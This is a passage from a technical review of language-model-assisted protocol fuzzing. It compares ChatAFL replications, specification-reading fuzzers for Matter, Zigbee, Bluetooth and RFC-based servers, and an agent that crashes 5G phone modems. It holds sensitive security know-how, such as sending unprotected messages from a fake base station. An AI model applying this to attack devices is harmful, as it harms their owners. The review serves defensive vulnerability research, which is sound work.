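| Exim | +3.9% | +4.0% | +73.0% | +65.6% |
| forked-daapd | +6.2% | +11.6% | +18.7% | +7.2% |
| Average | +5.8% | −4.2% | +47.6% | +32.5% |

ChatAFL led in transitions on every server, though by a smaller average margin, and in branches on only two. With two more FTP servers that the original experiment left out, ChatAFL covered 2.1% fewer branches than AFLNet on average. On Kamailio, the two measures moved sharply in opposite directions, which can happen when reply codes are used to represent states.

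ChatAFL's 24% loss on Kamailio is odd for a fuzzer that is largely AFLNet, and the researchers may have set it up incorrectly. ChatAFL sent Kamailio about twice as many messages per second as AFLNet did, so slowness does not explain the loss. HNPFuzzer, another extension of AFLNet, also lost 17% on Kamailio, so something about that server in this experiment may have favored unmodified AFLNet. Across the other seven text servers, ChatAFL gained 1.0% on average.

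The two groups also tested different versions of most servers. Only forked-daapd was the same version in both experiments, and ChatAFL's lead on it nearly doubled. That result comes from one server with five runs per fuzzer, but the original margin may have been real for the versions that Meng and colleagues tested. Other users of ChatAFL do not seem able to count on that margin.

ChatAFL's lead over AFLNet in the number of flaws found did not reappear either. On Live555, where Meng and colleagues had found most of their flaws, the two fuzzers each produced five distinct crashes. The APFuzz paper gives detection times for some of these crashes, including one that only ChatAFL triggered, after about 18 hours.

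*MultiFuzz* is more favorable to ChatAFL, which covered 1.8% more branches than AFLNet on Live555, compared with 2.4% in the original experiment. But the figures for the older fuzzers are strangely close to the original ones. AFLNet averaged 2,860 branches in both experiments, and NSFuzz averaged 2,807 in one and 2,808 in the other. Averages of three runs on a machine with a laptop processor would not normally match averages of ten runs on a large server to within one branch. *APFuzz* reports 2,799 branches for AFLNet on Live555. The *MultiFuzz* figures therefore add little confidence in the original result.

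*AFL-ICP* (2026) presents a fuzzer for industrial control protocols and tests it against ChatAFL and AFLNet. All three fuzzers used the same code to interpret messages, which removes a common source of unfairness. Over five 24-hour runs on each of seven programs, ChatAFL recorded more transitions than AFLNet on two programs, 35% fewer on one and almost the same number on the other four. ChatAFL's creators did not intend it for industrial protocols, which are binary, so the result is stronger evidence about the limits of its method than about the original experiment.

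### Equal seeds, equal time and newer models

The starting recordings, or seeds, can decide which fuzzer looks best. In one example from *Fuzzing* (2022), a study of how benchmarks shape results, researchers replaced seeds generated by one fuzzer with seeds from another, AFL. Every fuzzer did worse, but those based on AFL declined most, presumably because AFL had already tried the easy changes. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, found that a quarter do not specify what kind of seeds they used.

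The experiments on ProFuzzBench compare fuzzers more fairly, because the benchmark supplies the seeds. *APFuzz* gave each fuzzer the same recordings, one processor core and 24 hours. The conditions still differ in one way, because ChatAFL improves its seeds before the 24 hours begin. *APFuzz* excluded preparation from the time limit for every fuzzer, including writing the code that AFLNet needs by hand and adding the manual source-code annotations that NSFuzz needs. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, but much of the case for using a language model is that it replaces this manual work, and coverage after 24 hours does not measure that benefit.

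*Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* points out that some fuzzers are good at moving between states and others at testing a single state thoroughly, so the choice of servers in a benchmark can also favor one kind or the other. This risk is greatest for MultiFuzz, which was tested on only one server.

It is still unknown whether a person could produce the same gains by writing better seeds. ProtocolGPT's results show that seeds alone can make a large difference, because AFLNet was the same in every run. Wei and colleagues could have made seeds from the experts' state machines for comparison, but they did not report such a test. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Based LLM Evaluation For Protocol State Machine Inference* (2025) describes SeedMind, a system that has a model write and improve programs that generate seeds. In tests outside protocol fuzzing, on 166 ordinary programs, SeedMind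 reached coverage comparable to that of handmade seeds. If the same holds for network servers, the model's advantage is saving labor, and a team that already has good recordings should expect little from it.

There is little evidence on how newer models affect ChatAFL's performance. *SemFuzz* (2026) reran ChatAFL with GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 to make its own comparison fair, but it compared ChatAFL with other fuzzers, not with the GPT-3.5 version. A proper test would run ChatAFL with both models under otherwise identical conditions. The effect may be small on Live555, where better grammars would hardly help. A stronger model could help more with binary formats, where the scores for SSH and DICOM were low, or with suggesting what to try when fuzzing stalls.

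### Invalid and repetitive outputs

Critics of LLM-based fuzzing mainly complain that many model-written inputs are invalid, so the program rejects them at once, and that many resemble each other, so they test the same code again. *When Fuzzing Meets LLMs* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed recent work on fuzzing with language models and found that every system it covered had at least one of five problems, including these two. Its example of invalid output comes from the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routing information. The protocol's RFC has over 28,000 words, and models often leave out the length of an inner part of a message because the RFC describes that part far from the message as a whole.

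Their example of repetitive output is less convincing. They cite the ChatAFL paper for the claim that a model given little information about a streaming protocol covered only 4 of its 10 states, but they appear to have misread it. The 4 out of 10 are request types in the benchmark's recordings, which people made.

Jiang and colleagues recommend different approaches depending on how well the model's knowledge covers the target. For common protocols such as HTTP, they suggest prompting the model directly for test messages, explicitly requesting variety, and using coverage feedback to keep the search progressing. For less familiar targets, they suggest using the model to write a grammar or some starting examples and a conventional fuzzer to generate the final tests. For extremely complex software such as the Linux kernel, they advise against relying on a model at all.

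They tried some of this advice on database software. When they gave the model rules about which calls may follow which, the share of its test programs that worked rose from 14–22% to 33–39%. The programs written with the rules also covered 56% more branches on average, though most still failed.

Invalid tests are therefore less of a problem than they might seem, provided they run quickly. *Towards Reliable LLM-Driven Fuzz Testing* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fuzz4All, which uses a model to test compilers and similar programs, produced valid inputs 56% less often than traditional tools but reached 36.8% more code coverage. Cheng and colleagues treat the low validity as a defect, to be fixed by giving the model better information about the target and automatically returning errors to it. The higher coverage suggests that variety can matter more than validity, at least for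 compilers. The balance may differ for network servers, because each test takes longer and one bad message can end the session.

The remedies can also work against each other. ProtocolGPT keeps only the common answers throughout, and ChatAFL does the same for its grammars. This removes most invented answers, but it also removes rare correct ones, and fuzzers often need rare messages. *AFL-ICP* first seeks variety by giving the model the protocol's rules and querying it many times for different seeds, then uses a standard tool to remove redundant and invalid ones.

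None of this helps with logic errors, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ChatFuMe may miss them. Detecting such errors requires an oracle, a way to tell whether the server behaved correctly. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a language model extract the intended behavior from the RFC for this purpose.

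## Fuzzers that read the specification: mGPTFuzz, LLMIF and SemFuzz

For most protocols, only a long document in ordinary language fully describes how a server should respond. mGPTFuzz, LLMIF and SemFuzz give this document to a language model and have it extract machine-readable rules. MultiFuzz also let its model look up passages of the RFC, but only to produce better inputs, whereas these three systems use the standard both to produce inputs and as the oracle for judging responses.

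### How mGPTFuzz turns 1,258 pages into rules

Matter is a standard that lets smart-home devices from different manufacturers work together. More than 200 companies back it, including Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung. The first version came out in October 2022, and its specification has 1,258 pages. *From One Thousand Pages of Specification to Unveiling Hidden Bugs* (Ma, Luo and Zeng, 2024) presented mGPTFuzz, the first published fuzzer for Matter devices.

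Matter divides what devices can do into 67 clusters, such as switching on and off, setting a brightness or working a door lock. A cluster has commands, which tell the device to do something, and attributes, which record the device's current state. Each cluster has its own chapter in the specification, which suited GPT-4 because it could not process the whole document at once.

GPT-4 went through each chapter twice. On the first pass it listed the cluster's commands and attributes and the values each may take. On the second it described each command as a transition, giving the state the device must be in beforehand, the state it should be in afterwards, the valid and invalid values, and the error an invalid value should produce. mGPTFuzz then merged the transitions for each cluster into a state machine. This produced 52 state machines with 522 transitions in total. The other 15 clusters have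 no commands. The largest state machine, for door locks, has 46 states. The whole conversion took about 15 minutes.

To guard against invented rules, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, showed it a worked example and told it to answer only from the text. They also kept the majority answer from several attempts, as in ChatAFL.

Three of the researchers spent nine hours in total comparing 100 randomly chosen transitions with the specification, and found no errors. If 3% of all the transitions had been wrong, a sample of 100 would have missed every error only about 5% of the time, so the true error rate was probably low. The researchers checked only one of the 52 state machines for omissions, comparing it with its chapter of the specification, and found nothing missing. Fuzzing would not reveal an omission, because a rule that GPT-4 overlooked would produce no test.

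### Testing a device from the outside

AFLNet and ChatAFL measure code coverage, so they need a specially compiled copy of the program they test. Testers can rarely use such a copy with household devices, because many manufacturers do not publish their firmware (the software inside the device) and most devices will not run a modified version.

mGPTFuzz avoids the problem by acting as a Matter controller, the role that a smart speaker normally plays in a home. When a device joins, it tells the controller which clusters it supports, so the fuzzer knows which commands to test without consulting a manual. The controller also encrypts its own messages, so encryption does not get in the way. The only manual step for each new device is pairing it with the fuzzer.

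The fuzzer then works through the state machines. For each transition, it tries ordinary values, values at the edge of the permitted range and invalid values. It also changes the number and type of values in a command, and sends some commands that the device does not list as supported. These are conventional fuzzing techniques, which mGPTFuzz applies without further help from the model.

After each message, mGPTFuzz checks the device's reply and then reads the relevant attributes. If it tells a lamp to switch on, for example, the standard says the lamp should report success and its on/off attribute should change to "on". A lamp that reports success but leaves the attribute at "off" has failed the test, though it has not crashed. If the command was invalid, the lamp should return an error and stay as it was. A lost connection indicates a crash.

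### What the 147 bugs were

Ma and colleagues bought 23 popular devices, including plugs, bulbs, sensors, hubs and a lock. Testing took one to five hours per device and revealed 147 new bugs, most of which are not security vulnerabilities.

| Kind of bug | Number | Classed as a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| The device crashes | 5 | Yes |
| The device does not crash but stops responding | 56 | Yes |
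| The device behaves incorrectly but keeps working | 86 | No |
| Total | 147 | 61 |

All 61 vulnerabilities allow denial of service, meaning that an attacker can put the device out of action. The paper does not report that any of them lets an attacker take over a device or read private data. The attacker must also either be a legitimate user of other Matter devices in the building or get a malicious device accepted into the network. The harm could still extend beyond the device. The researchers give the example of a crashed thermostat that causes an automation rule to open a window.

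The total of 147 counts a flaw once for each device that has it. Two flaws occurred on all 23 devices, so they account for 46 of the 147 bugs. Both were in the software development kit that manufacturers use to build Matter devices. The specification requires devices to refuse to delete a certain encryption key, but the kit's developers had missed that requirement. A device that deleted the key ignored all further requests until its owner paired it again. The developers fixed both flaws in Matter 1.1, but devices already in homes need an update from their manufacturer.

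Counting these two flaws once each reduces the total from 147 to 103. The number of separate programming mistakes is probably lower still, since other flaws may also recur across devices. The researchers requested one CVE for each group of similar flaws, so the three CVEs cover the two flaws in the kit and the five crashes.

Only ten of the 147 bugs depended on the state of the device, though these include four of the five crashes. For most of the bugs, then, the map of states was less useful than the specification's information on which values are allowed and how the device should respond to disallowed values.

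For comparison, the researchers ran Snipuzz, an earlier fuzzer for household devices, for 24 hours on each device. It found nothing, even after they adapted it to Matter's encryption. But Snipuzz detects only crashes, so it could have found at most five of the 147 bugs. It also learns its commands from manufacturers' published test scripts. Only six of the 23 devices had such scripts, and the scripts did not include the commands that caused the five crashes. When the researchers supplied messages with those commands, Snipuzz failed to divide them into the right parts.

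The comparison shows that Snipuzz is a poor fit for Matter. It provides little evidence about GPT-4's contribution, because the researchers did not run mGPTFuzz with handwritten state machines. They argue for using a model mainly because it saves labor. Three new versions of Matter appeared in the 19 months after the first, and someone would have had to revise handwritten rules each time. The standard has continued to change, and UL Solutions' *Matter testing and certification services* gives November 2025 as the release date of Matter 1.5.

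### LLMIF and later work on connected devices

*LLMIF* (2024), by Wang, Yu and Luo, appeared three months before the mGPTFuzz paper and targets Zigbee, an older wireless protocol for household devices. It uses the model to extract message formats and the dependencies between messages from the Zigbee standard, and to reason about the device's responses. mGPTFuzz needs the model only before testing begins, because ordinary code can compare a response with a finished state machine.

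LLMIF covered 55.2% more of the protocol's messages and 53.9% more code than existing Zigbee fuzzers. It found 11 vulnerabilities in commercial devices, eight of them previously unknown.

Both systems date from 2024 and used models that are now well out of date, but researchers have since extended the approach to larger standards. *BSFuzzer* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power form of Bluetooth, whose specification has over 3,000 pages. The fuzzer tests both forbidden field values and messages that arrive at the wrong stage. It found 36 security issues on nine chip modules and ten smartphones, of which 34 were new and nine received CVEs. It covered 9.34% more code than the best of four other tools, which included LLMIF.

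The two flaws on all 23 Matter devices showed that one mistake in a shared software kit can spread to every product built with it. Testing the kits directly can be more efficient than buying devices to test. *LLM-Assisted IoT Testing* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the group behind mGPTFuzz, looked for departures from the standard in Matter's kits. *MCPGuard* (2026) does the same for kits that implement the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data.

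Companies have also begun to use related methods. *Industry Practice of LLM-Assisted Protocol Fuzzing for Commercial Communication Modules* describes FuzzCM, which was developed with China Mobile IoT and uses a language model to look up reference material and write message templates. FuzzCM found 21 new bugs in five cellular modules, which connect machines to mobile networks. The developers have fixed 15 of the bugs.

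### How SemFuzz turns a sentence into a verdict

mGPTFuzz benefits from Matter's orderly specification, in which each command has a description of its effects. RFCs are less regular. A requirement for the sender may be in one paragraph and the correct reaction to a violation in another, or the RFC may leave the reaction for the reader to infer. *SemFuzz* deals with this by having the model build each rule in two steps.

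First, SemFuzz splits the RFC into paragraphs, attaches the chapter headings to each one for context, and asks the model to pick out requirements for particular types of message. The model then completes each requirement as a rule with five parts:

- the protocol
- the type of message
- the field that the rule concerns
- the construction constraint, which says what the sender must do
- the processing expectation, which says how the receiver should respond

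The model then plans one or more ways to break the construction constraint and predicts the receiver's response. SemFuzz allows only two predictions. "Normal" means the receiver carries on as usual, and "error" means it rejects the message or does not reply. If the actual response does not fall into the predicted category, SemFuzz reports a potential vulnerability.

As an example of the whole process, suppose the standard for a restaurant-booking protocol contains this sentence: "A booking request must contain exactly one date, and the server must reject a request with more than one."

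| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the requirement | Model | A booking request must contain exactly one date |
| Complete the rule | Model | Field: date. The client sends one date. The server rejects more than one |
| Plan a violation | Model | Add a second date. Predicted response: error |
| List the changes | Model | Insert another date after the existing one |
| Build the message | Ordinary code | A recorded request for May 3 that now also asks for May 4, with its stated length corrected |
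| Send and compare | Ordinary code | The server confirms the booking. Error predicted, normal observed: potential vulnerability |

The server in the example broke the standard by not returning an error, but someone still has to decide whether this does any harm. If the server ignores the second date, the developers may reasonably call it a minor bug. It is more serious if one program in the restaurant reads the first date and another reads the second, because a customer could pay the lower Tuesday price and get a table on Saturday. Real protocols have similar problems when two programs interpret the same message differently.

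The model lists changes to a recorded message because it is bad at writing binary messages directly, where adding one field can mean correcting several length fields elsewhere. When GPT-4o edited the raw messages directly, the average share of usable tests fell from 87% to 36% (from 79% to 6% for TLS), and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities fell from ten to two. Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code made a larger difference than any other design choice the researchers tested.

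### What SemFuzz found

The researchers tested seven implementations. Four are parts of Windows that handle DNS, IPv6, TLS and web requests, and Microsoft does not publish their source code. The other three, OpenSSL, LibreSSL and the web server Nginx, are open source. SemFuzz reported 16 potential vulnerabilities, and the developers confirmed ten and have fixed them all. Five of the ten were previously unknown, and four of those have CVEs.

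All the confirmed vulnerabilities were in the Windows components. This could mean the open-source programs follow the standards more closely, perhaps because outsiders can inspect and fuzz them more easily. It could also result from the versions the researchers chose.

SemFuzz is mainly meant to find flaws that do not cause a crash, but according to the paper's descriptions, six of the ten crashed the system under test. An ordinary crash oracle would have caught these six given the same messages, so reading the standard helped mainly by suggesting what to send. Detecting the other four required the predicted response. In one, the DNS server stored records it had not asked for. In two, the TLS component accepted a message whose parts were in a forbidden order, and in the last, the web component accepted a badly formed header.

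Bleem, the best of the four rival fuzzers, found five vulnerabilities, while HDiff found two, ChatAFL one and Fuzztruction-Net none. HDiff, ChatAFL and Fuzztruction-Net could run on only some of the targets. Fuzztruction-Net, for example, needs source code, so it could test only the three open-source programs, and SemFuzz found nothing in those either. Bleem also found a flaw that SemFuzz missed, in the LibreSSL code that reads security certificates. Certificates have their own standard, and the researchers had given SemFuzz only the RFC for TLS.

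According to a note in the paper, an earlier version of SemFuzz, which built its rules without a language model, had already found two of the five vulnerabilities counted as new. Two others have CVE identifiers from 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so an earlier version presumably found those too. The experiment therefore shows that a model can replace handwritten rules and still find the same flaws, but it is weaker evidence that a model finds flaws that handwritten rules would miss. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the published flaws.

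Newer models made little difference. With GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of GPT-4o, SemFuzz again found ten real vulnerabilities and produced 15 reports instead of 16. With the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, it found nine and produced 18 reports. The researchers conclude that the design matters more than the model. It may also be that a better model had little more to find, because these targets contained few other flaws that SemFuzz can detect.

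### How accurately models read standards

The SemFuzz paper also reports how accurately the system extracts rules from RFCs. Eight master's students annotated four RFCs by hand and, after experts had settled their disagreements, produced a reference set of 1,721 rules in 28 hours. On average, 77% of the rules that SemFuzz extracted matched a rule in this set, and it found 84% of the set's rules. The scoring used strict matching for message and field names, so some of the mismatches may be harmless.

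*RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tests eight models on a harder problem, understanding how the rules fit together. Its 1,482 questions are based on state machines for 16 protocols, built partly by hand. The questions cover four tasks: predicting what happens next, naming the condition that causes a transition, working out the previous state, and listing every route between two states. The models answered each question under four conditions: with a ready-made table of transitions, with RFC passages selected by a person, with RFC passages selected by ChatGPT, and with no help.

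The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Task | Ready-made table | Passages chosen by a person | Passages chosen by ChatGPT | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state and actions | 95 | 52 | 42 | 38 |
| Condition for a transition | 86 | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Previous state | 75 | 41 | 33 | 29 |
| All routes between two states | 65 | 23 | 22 | 18 |

The models could use a clear table well, at least for single transitions, but often failed to extract the same information from prose. Passages that ChatGPT had selected barely helped compared with no text. This is a problem for systems that retrieve a few passages from an RFC and rely on the model to understand them.

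Across all four kinds of help, the models named the next state correctly 80% of the time but the accompanying actions only 46% of the time. An oracle often depends on these actions, for example whether the server should send an error or silently close the connection.

RTSP, the streaming protocol from the ChatAFL experiments, had the lowest average score of all 16 protocols. GPT-3.5 had reproduced RTSP's message formats almost perfectly, so reproducing message formats appears to be a different skill from working out what the messages do. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues used RTSP 2.0, whose RFC presents 33 transitions in large tables.

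Several features of the benchmark probably make the models look worse than they would in a fuzzer. An answer that left out half of a two-part condition counted as wrong. The researchers limited answers to 1,000 tokens, although raising the limit to 5,000 for one model improved its score on one task only from 31% to 34%. The models could not check their answers with tools. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available.

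These scores are lower than mGPTFuzz's 100 correct transitions out of 100 partly because Matter's specification keeps each command's rules together, whereas some RFCs scatter them over many sections. The two studies also measured different things. Ma and colleagues checked whether the transitions GPT-4 listed were correct, not whether it had left any out. SemFuzz mostly needs rules about single fields, which are easier to extract than a complete state machine.

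### What happens when the model misreads a rule

In the booking example, suppose that a later section of the standard allows two dates for overnight events. A model that missed this section would report a correct server as faulty, and someone would have to investigate the false alarm. If the model instead read "exactly one date" as "at least one date", it would test requests with no date but never send one with two. It would then miss the server's flaw, and no failed test would reveal the misreading.

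Omissions may be the more common problem. For most of the protocols in the RFCLLM benchmark, the models left out valid routes between states more often than they made up false ones.

SemFuzz relies on people to catch false alarms after the tests. Of its six false alarms, two came from the model's mistakes, one a badly planned violation and the other a wrong list of changes. Two more came from how the researchers had configured the test servers. The remaining two were real departures from the standard in OpenSSL, but its developers did not count them as vulnerabilities because they would be difficult to exploit. Counting those two, 12 of the 16 reports identified a server that violated the standard.

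This is a better record than one would expect if 23% of the extracted rules were seriously wrong. One likely reason is that SemFuzz predicts only "normal" or "error", so a rule with wrong details can still lead to the right prediction. But for the same reason, a server can return the wrong kind of error and still pass the test.

Using a model to judge the responses introduces another source of mistakes. BSFuzzer's model extracted information from the Bluetooth specification with 85% to 97% accuracy, depending on the kind of information. When it compared devices' responses with the expected behavior, it was right 85.8% of the time for rules about fields and 74.0% for rules about states. mGPTFuzz avoids the errors in judging by using ordinary code to compare responses, but this requires rules precise enough for a program to apply.

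*Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes NeTestLLM, a system for testing routers that tries to catch misreadings by running the tests and learning from the failures. Its agents divide an RFC into functional modules, extract the fields, states and message sequences, and write test cases in ordinary language with the expected results. Other agents turn these into scripts for the test equipment and settings for the router. A similar system, *iPanda* (2025), writes test programs from a standard and repairs them after running them, which made its programs succeed 4.7 to 10.8 times as often as those from a model used alone.

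NeTestLLM generated 4,632 test cases for three routing protocols. The researchers compared these with a list of past bugs in FRRouting, an open-source routing program, and judged that the tests covered 41 of them, meaning that a test case addressed the behavior in question. The test suites in China's national standards covered 11. The researchers assessed coverage using keyword searches, a model's preliminary judgment and human review, so the 41 are not bugs that NeTestLLM found by itself.

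In a separate experiment with 29 existing test cases, human reviewers accepted 89.7% of NeTestLLM's scripts and 93.1% of its router settings. The researchers estimate that engineers can produce scripts 8.65 times faster with NeTestLLM, at about 12 minutes each instead of 1.74 hours. The estimate includes time for correcting faulty scripts but apparently not for identifying them.

NeTestLLM has two feedback loops. If a test fails, the agents first treat the script or the settings as the cause and try to repair them. If repeated repairs do not help, the system rewrites the test case. If the new version also fails, a human expert decides whether the fault lies in the test, the equipment or the router.

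This catches many misreadings, but only those that make a test fail. It misses any misread rule that the router happens to satisfy. A test that correctly exposes a bug fails in the same way as a mistaken one, so the agents might "repair" a good test until the faulty router passes. The researchers acknowledge that they check the correctness of test cases only indirectly.

Running the same test on several implementations could also catch misreadings, because if they all break a rule, the model has probably misunderstood it. In the Matter experiment, however, this check would have dismissed the most widespread flaws that mGPTFuzz found. All 23 devices broke the rule about deleting the key because they shared the same faulty code, and GPT-4 had read the rule correctly.

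## 5uGue: an agent that runs the whole test loop on 5G phones

Most of the systems described so far are LLM-assisted. 5uGue, which Hua and colleagues presented in October 2026, is the clearest published example of agentic protocol fuzzing, in which the model itself chooses each test.

5uGue tests the modems of 5G phones. A modem handles the phone's radio connection and runs its own proprietary firmware, so 5uGue has to work without code coverage, as mGPTFuzz did with Matter devices. The modem also processes some messages before it and the network have set up any security. Hua and colleagues concentrated on these messages because an attacker with a fake base station could send them without knowing secret keys.

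### How a session works

A session lasts up to 60 turns. In each turn, the model receives its instructions and a record of the session so far, and replies with requests to use tools. The tools can search the web and a collection of research papers, inspect recorded 5G traffic, run a test on the phone and read the phone's logs. Ordinary code carries out the requests and adds the results to the record for the next turn.

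The model usually begins with research. In a session that Hua and colleagues describe in detail, it spent the first 14 turns looking for published flaws in similar modems and taking notes, then began testing in turn 15. Each test is a short program, written by the model, that alters selected messages on their way to the phone. The model then receives a report of whether the modem crashed, how many messages the program altered and whether the conversation reached a new stage. It records the results, revises its plan and writes the next test. After the first crash in a session, ordinary code changes the model's instructions so that it looks for different crashes.

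The model relies on ordinary software for part of this work. 5uGue has about 16,000 lines of Python, including its own tests, and it sends the altered messages using software from 5Ghoul, a conventional 5G fuzzer that two of the same researchers helped create. 5Ghoul is also the baseline in the experiments, so they mainly compare two ways of choosing tests on similar software.

### Memory, forced reviews and the crash detector

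A session produces more text than the model can use effectively at once, so ordinary code summarizes older messages. The summaries can omit important details, such as which alterations the model has already tried. The model therefore also keeps a written plan, which the code inserts into the instructions at every turn, and a searchable store of findings and test results.

The model may also keep pursuing an idea that does not work. If five tests in a row cause no crash and reach no new stage, the code prompts the model to review its test history and rewrite its plan before testing again. The review includes checking whether the failed tests altered any messages, because a test that waits for a message that never arrives can look the same as one the modem handled correctly.

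The model can also get stuck on an idea that does work, repeating whatever caused the last crash. To encourage variety, 5uGue defines eight kinds of alteration. The model has to label each test with one of them and is told not to use the same kind more than three times in a row.

Ordinary code, not the model, decides whether a test succeeded. It searches the phone's logs for error messages that do not occur in normal operation, and compares each crash with a list that the model cannot access. This avoids the kind of mistakes that BSFuzzer's model made when judging responses, but it misses logic errors, as does any oracle that recognizes only crashes.

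Hua and colleagues did not test the agent without its memory, the forced reviews or the variety rule, so it is unknown how much each helps.

### Results on five phones

The researchers tested five phones from three manufacturers. Four have MediaTek modems and one has a UNISOC modem; none has a Qualcomm modem. According to market figures the researchers cite, MediaTek supplied 32% of the main chips in smartphones shipped worldwide in early 2026, and UNISOC supplied 14%.

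5uGue, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran five times on each phone, in sessions of 49 to 133 minutes. 5Ghoul ran five times for 150 minutes each. The table shows the average number of crashes per session. A crash counts as unique if its identifier has not already appeared in the same session.

| Modem | Phone's security patch | 5uGue, all crashes | 5uGue, unique | 5Ghoul, all crashes | 5Ghoul, unique |
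|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek Dimensity 900 | May 2023 | 32.2 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 6300 | August 2025 | 22.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9000 | February 2026 | 26.6 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | September 2025 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNISOC UD710 | December 2020 | 11.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 21.0 | 4.48 | 1.2 | 0.52 |

5uGue caused at least one crash in each of its 25 sessions, while 5Ghoul did so in only nine of 25. The agent ran tests much more slowly but chose them far better. It caused 525 crashes in 2,091 tests, about one in every four, while 5Ghoul caused 30 in roughly 49,600 rounds, about one in every 1,650. A round differs slightly from a test, because 5Ghoul may alter several messages during one connection to the phone, but this cannot explain such a large gap.

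The 12.8 to 1 ratio for all crashes in the paper's abstract compares the best 5uGue session on each phone with the best 5Ghoul session, 167 crashes against 13. The ratio of the averages is even higher, at 17.5 to 1, although comparing best runs often exaggerates an advantage. 5Ghoul usually found nothing, so its best runs were far above its average.

The bigger problem is that both ratios include repeats of the same crash. For unique crashes, the ratio is 8.6 for the averages and 5.2 for the best runs. That is still a large advantage, but there were few sessions, and 5uGue's results were erratic on some phones. Its five sessions on the UNISOC phone, for example, produced 1, 3, 4, 17 and 33 crashes.

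5uGue also triggered a first crash faster than 5Ghoul. On the Dimensity 900 phone it took 4.5 minutes on average, compared with 88 minutes for 5Ghoul. Two of 5Ghoul's five runs on that phone ended without a crash, and the researchers counted each as 151 minutes. 5Ghoul's average is probably too low as a result, since the real times would have been longer. The comparison is cleaner on the Dimensity 9000 phone, which both fuzzers crashed in every run. 5uGue averaged 3.4 minutes and 5Ghoul 17.3, a fivefold difference.

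5uGue could read about known flaws before it started, an advantage that has little to do with how well it plans. 5Ghoul's creators had already published ten crash identifiers for the Dimensity 900, along with programs to reproduce known attacks. Of the 161 crashes that 5uGue caused on that phone, 97 had published identifiers, so the agent beat 5Ghoul partly by using what 5Ghoul's creators had found earlier. The researchers did not compare 5uGue with a simple program that replays the published tests and makes random changes to them, which would have been a useful additional baseline.

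### What better research and more tests added

Hua and colleagues built three versions of the agent and ran each five times on the Dimensity 900 phone with Sonnet 4.6. V1 has the basic tools. V2 can also retrieve code properly from GitHub. V3 can also run up to five tests per request, and it keeps about four times as much of the session's record before condensing it. The five-phone comparison used V3.

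| Version | Tests per session | Minutes | All crashes | Unique crashes | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 22 | 31 | 7.2 | 3.6 | $8.59 |
| V2 | 24 | 28 | 12.8 | 7.0 | $9.29 |
| V3 | 92 | 89 | 32.2 | 10.0 | $21.98 |

Better access to GitHub mainly helped the agent reproduce known flaws. Crashes with published identifiers rose from 4.4 per session with V1 to 10.4 with V2, while other crashes fell from 2.8 to 2.4. V2's first test usually crashed the phone, before the agent had any results from that phone to learn from.

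V3 improved on V2 by running more tests, not by choosing them better. It ran almost four times as many tests but caused fewer crashes per 100 tests (35, compared with 54 for V2). Sessions are limited by number of turns rather than time, so V3 also ran for three times as long, and it caused fewer crashes per hour (22, compared with 28 for V2). V2 might have slowed down too if its sessions had continued, so the hourly rates don't show that it is the better version. V3's extra tests also produced far more crashes without published identifiers, an average of 12.8 per session, although two of its five sessions produced none.

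### Six models at very different prices

The researchers also ran V3 with five other models on the Dimensity 900 phone. All six models came out between February and June 2026. The table shows the results of five sessions with each model.

| Model | Average crashes | Fewest and most in a session | Model cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.8 | 27–51 | $4.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2 | 16–52 | $21.98 |
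| GPT-5.5 | 29.2 | 4–42 | $36.40 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 20.4 | 12–43 | $2.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.2 | 8–23 | $2.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 | 0–12 | $6.28 |

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caused the most crashes, at a fifth of the price of Sonnet 4.6. But its lead over Sonnet is small compared with the variation between sessions, and Sonnet found more unique crashes (10.0 per session, against Kimi's 8.6). Gemini's average is low partly because some of its sessions were short. One ended after 20 turns and six tests, and another included only 14 tests. The researchers do not explain why these sessions were short.

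Input made up about 95% of the cost of an average Sonnet session. Each session used about 7 million input tokens but only 70,000 output tokens, on average, because every turn sends the instructions and the accumulated record to the model again. At the same prices, the 25 Sonnet sessions on the five phones cost about $520. These figures exclude the phones, the radio equipment and the researchers' time. A later section considers what these costs mean for attackers.

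Hua and colleagues also scored the agent's research from 0 to 5, according to how precisely it described known flaws. Across the six models, the correlation between this score and the number of crashes was 0.66. This is weak evidence that better research leads to more crashes, because a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance with so few models. The score also partly depends on crashes, since the agent can get a 5 only by causing one.

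### From 1,370 crashes to two new vulnerabilities

A crash is a single modem failure. Its identifier is a piece of text in the phone's log, which typically gives the place in the firmware where the failure occurred. Counting unique identifiers removes repeats but does not give the number of flaws, because one flaw can cause failures in several places and two flaws can cause failures in the same place. The researchers did not have the source code, so they could not trace the crashes to their causes.

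A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and it is new only if nobody has reported it before. The numbers fall sharply from one category to the next:

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Crashes in all 70 sessions on 5G phones | 1,370 |
| Unique crashes | 46 |
| Unique crashes that vendors confirmed but others had already reported | 44 |
| New vulnerabilities that a vendor confirmed | 2 |

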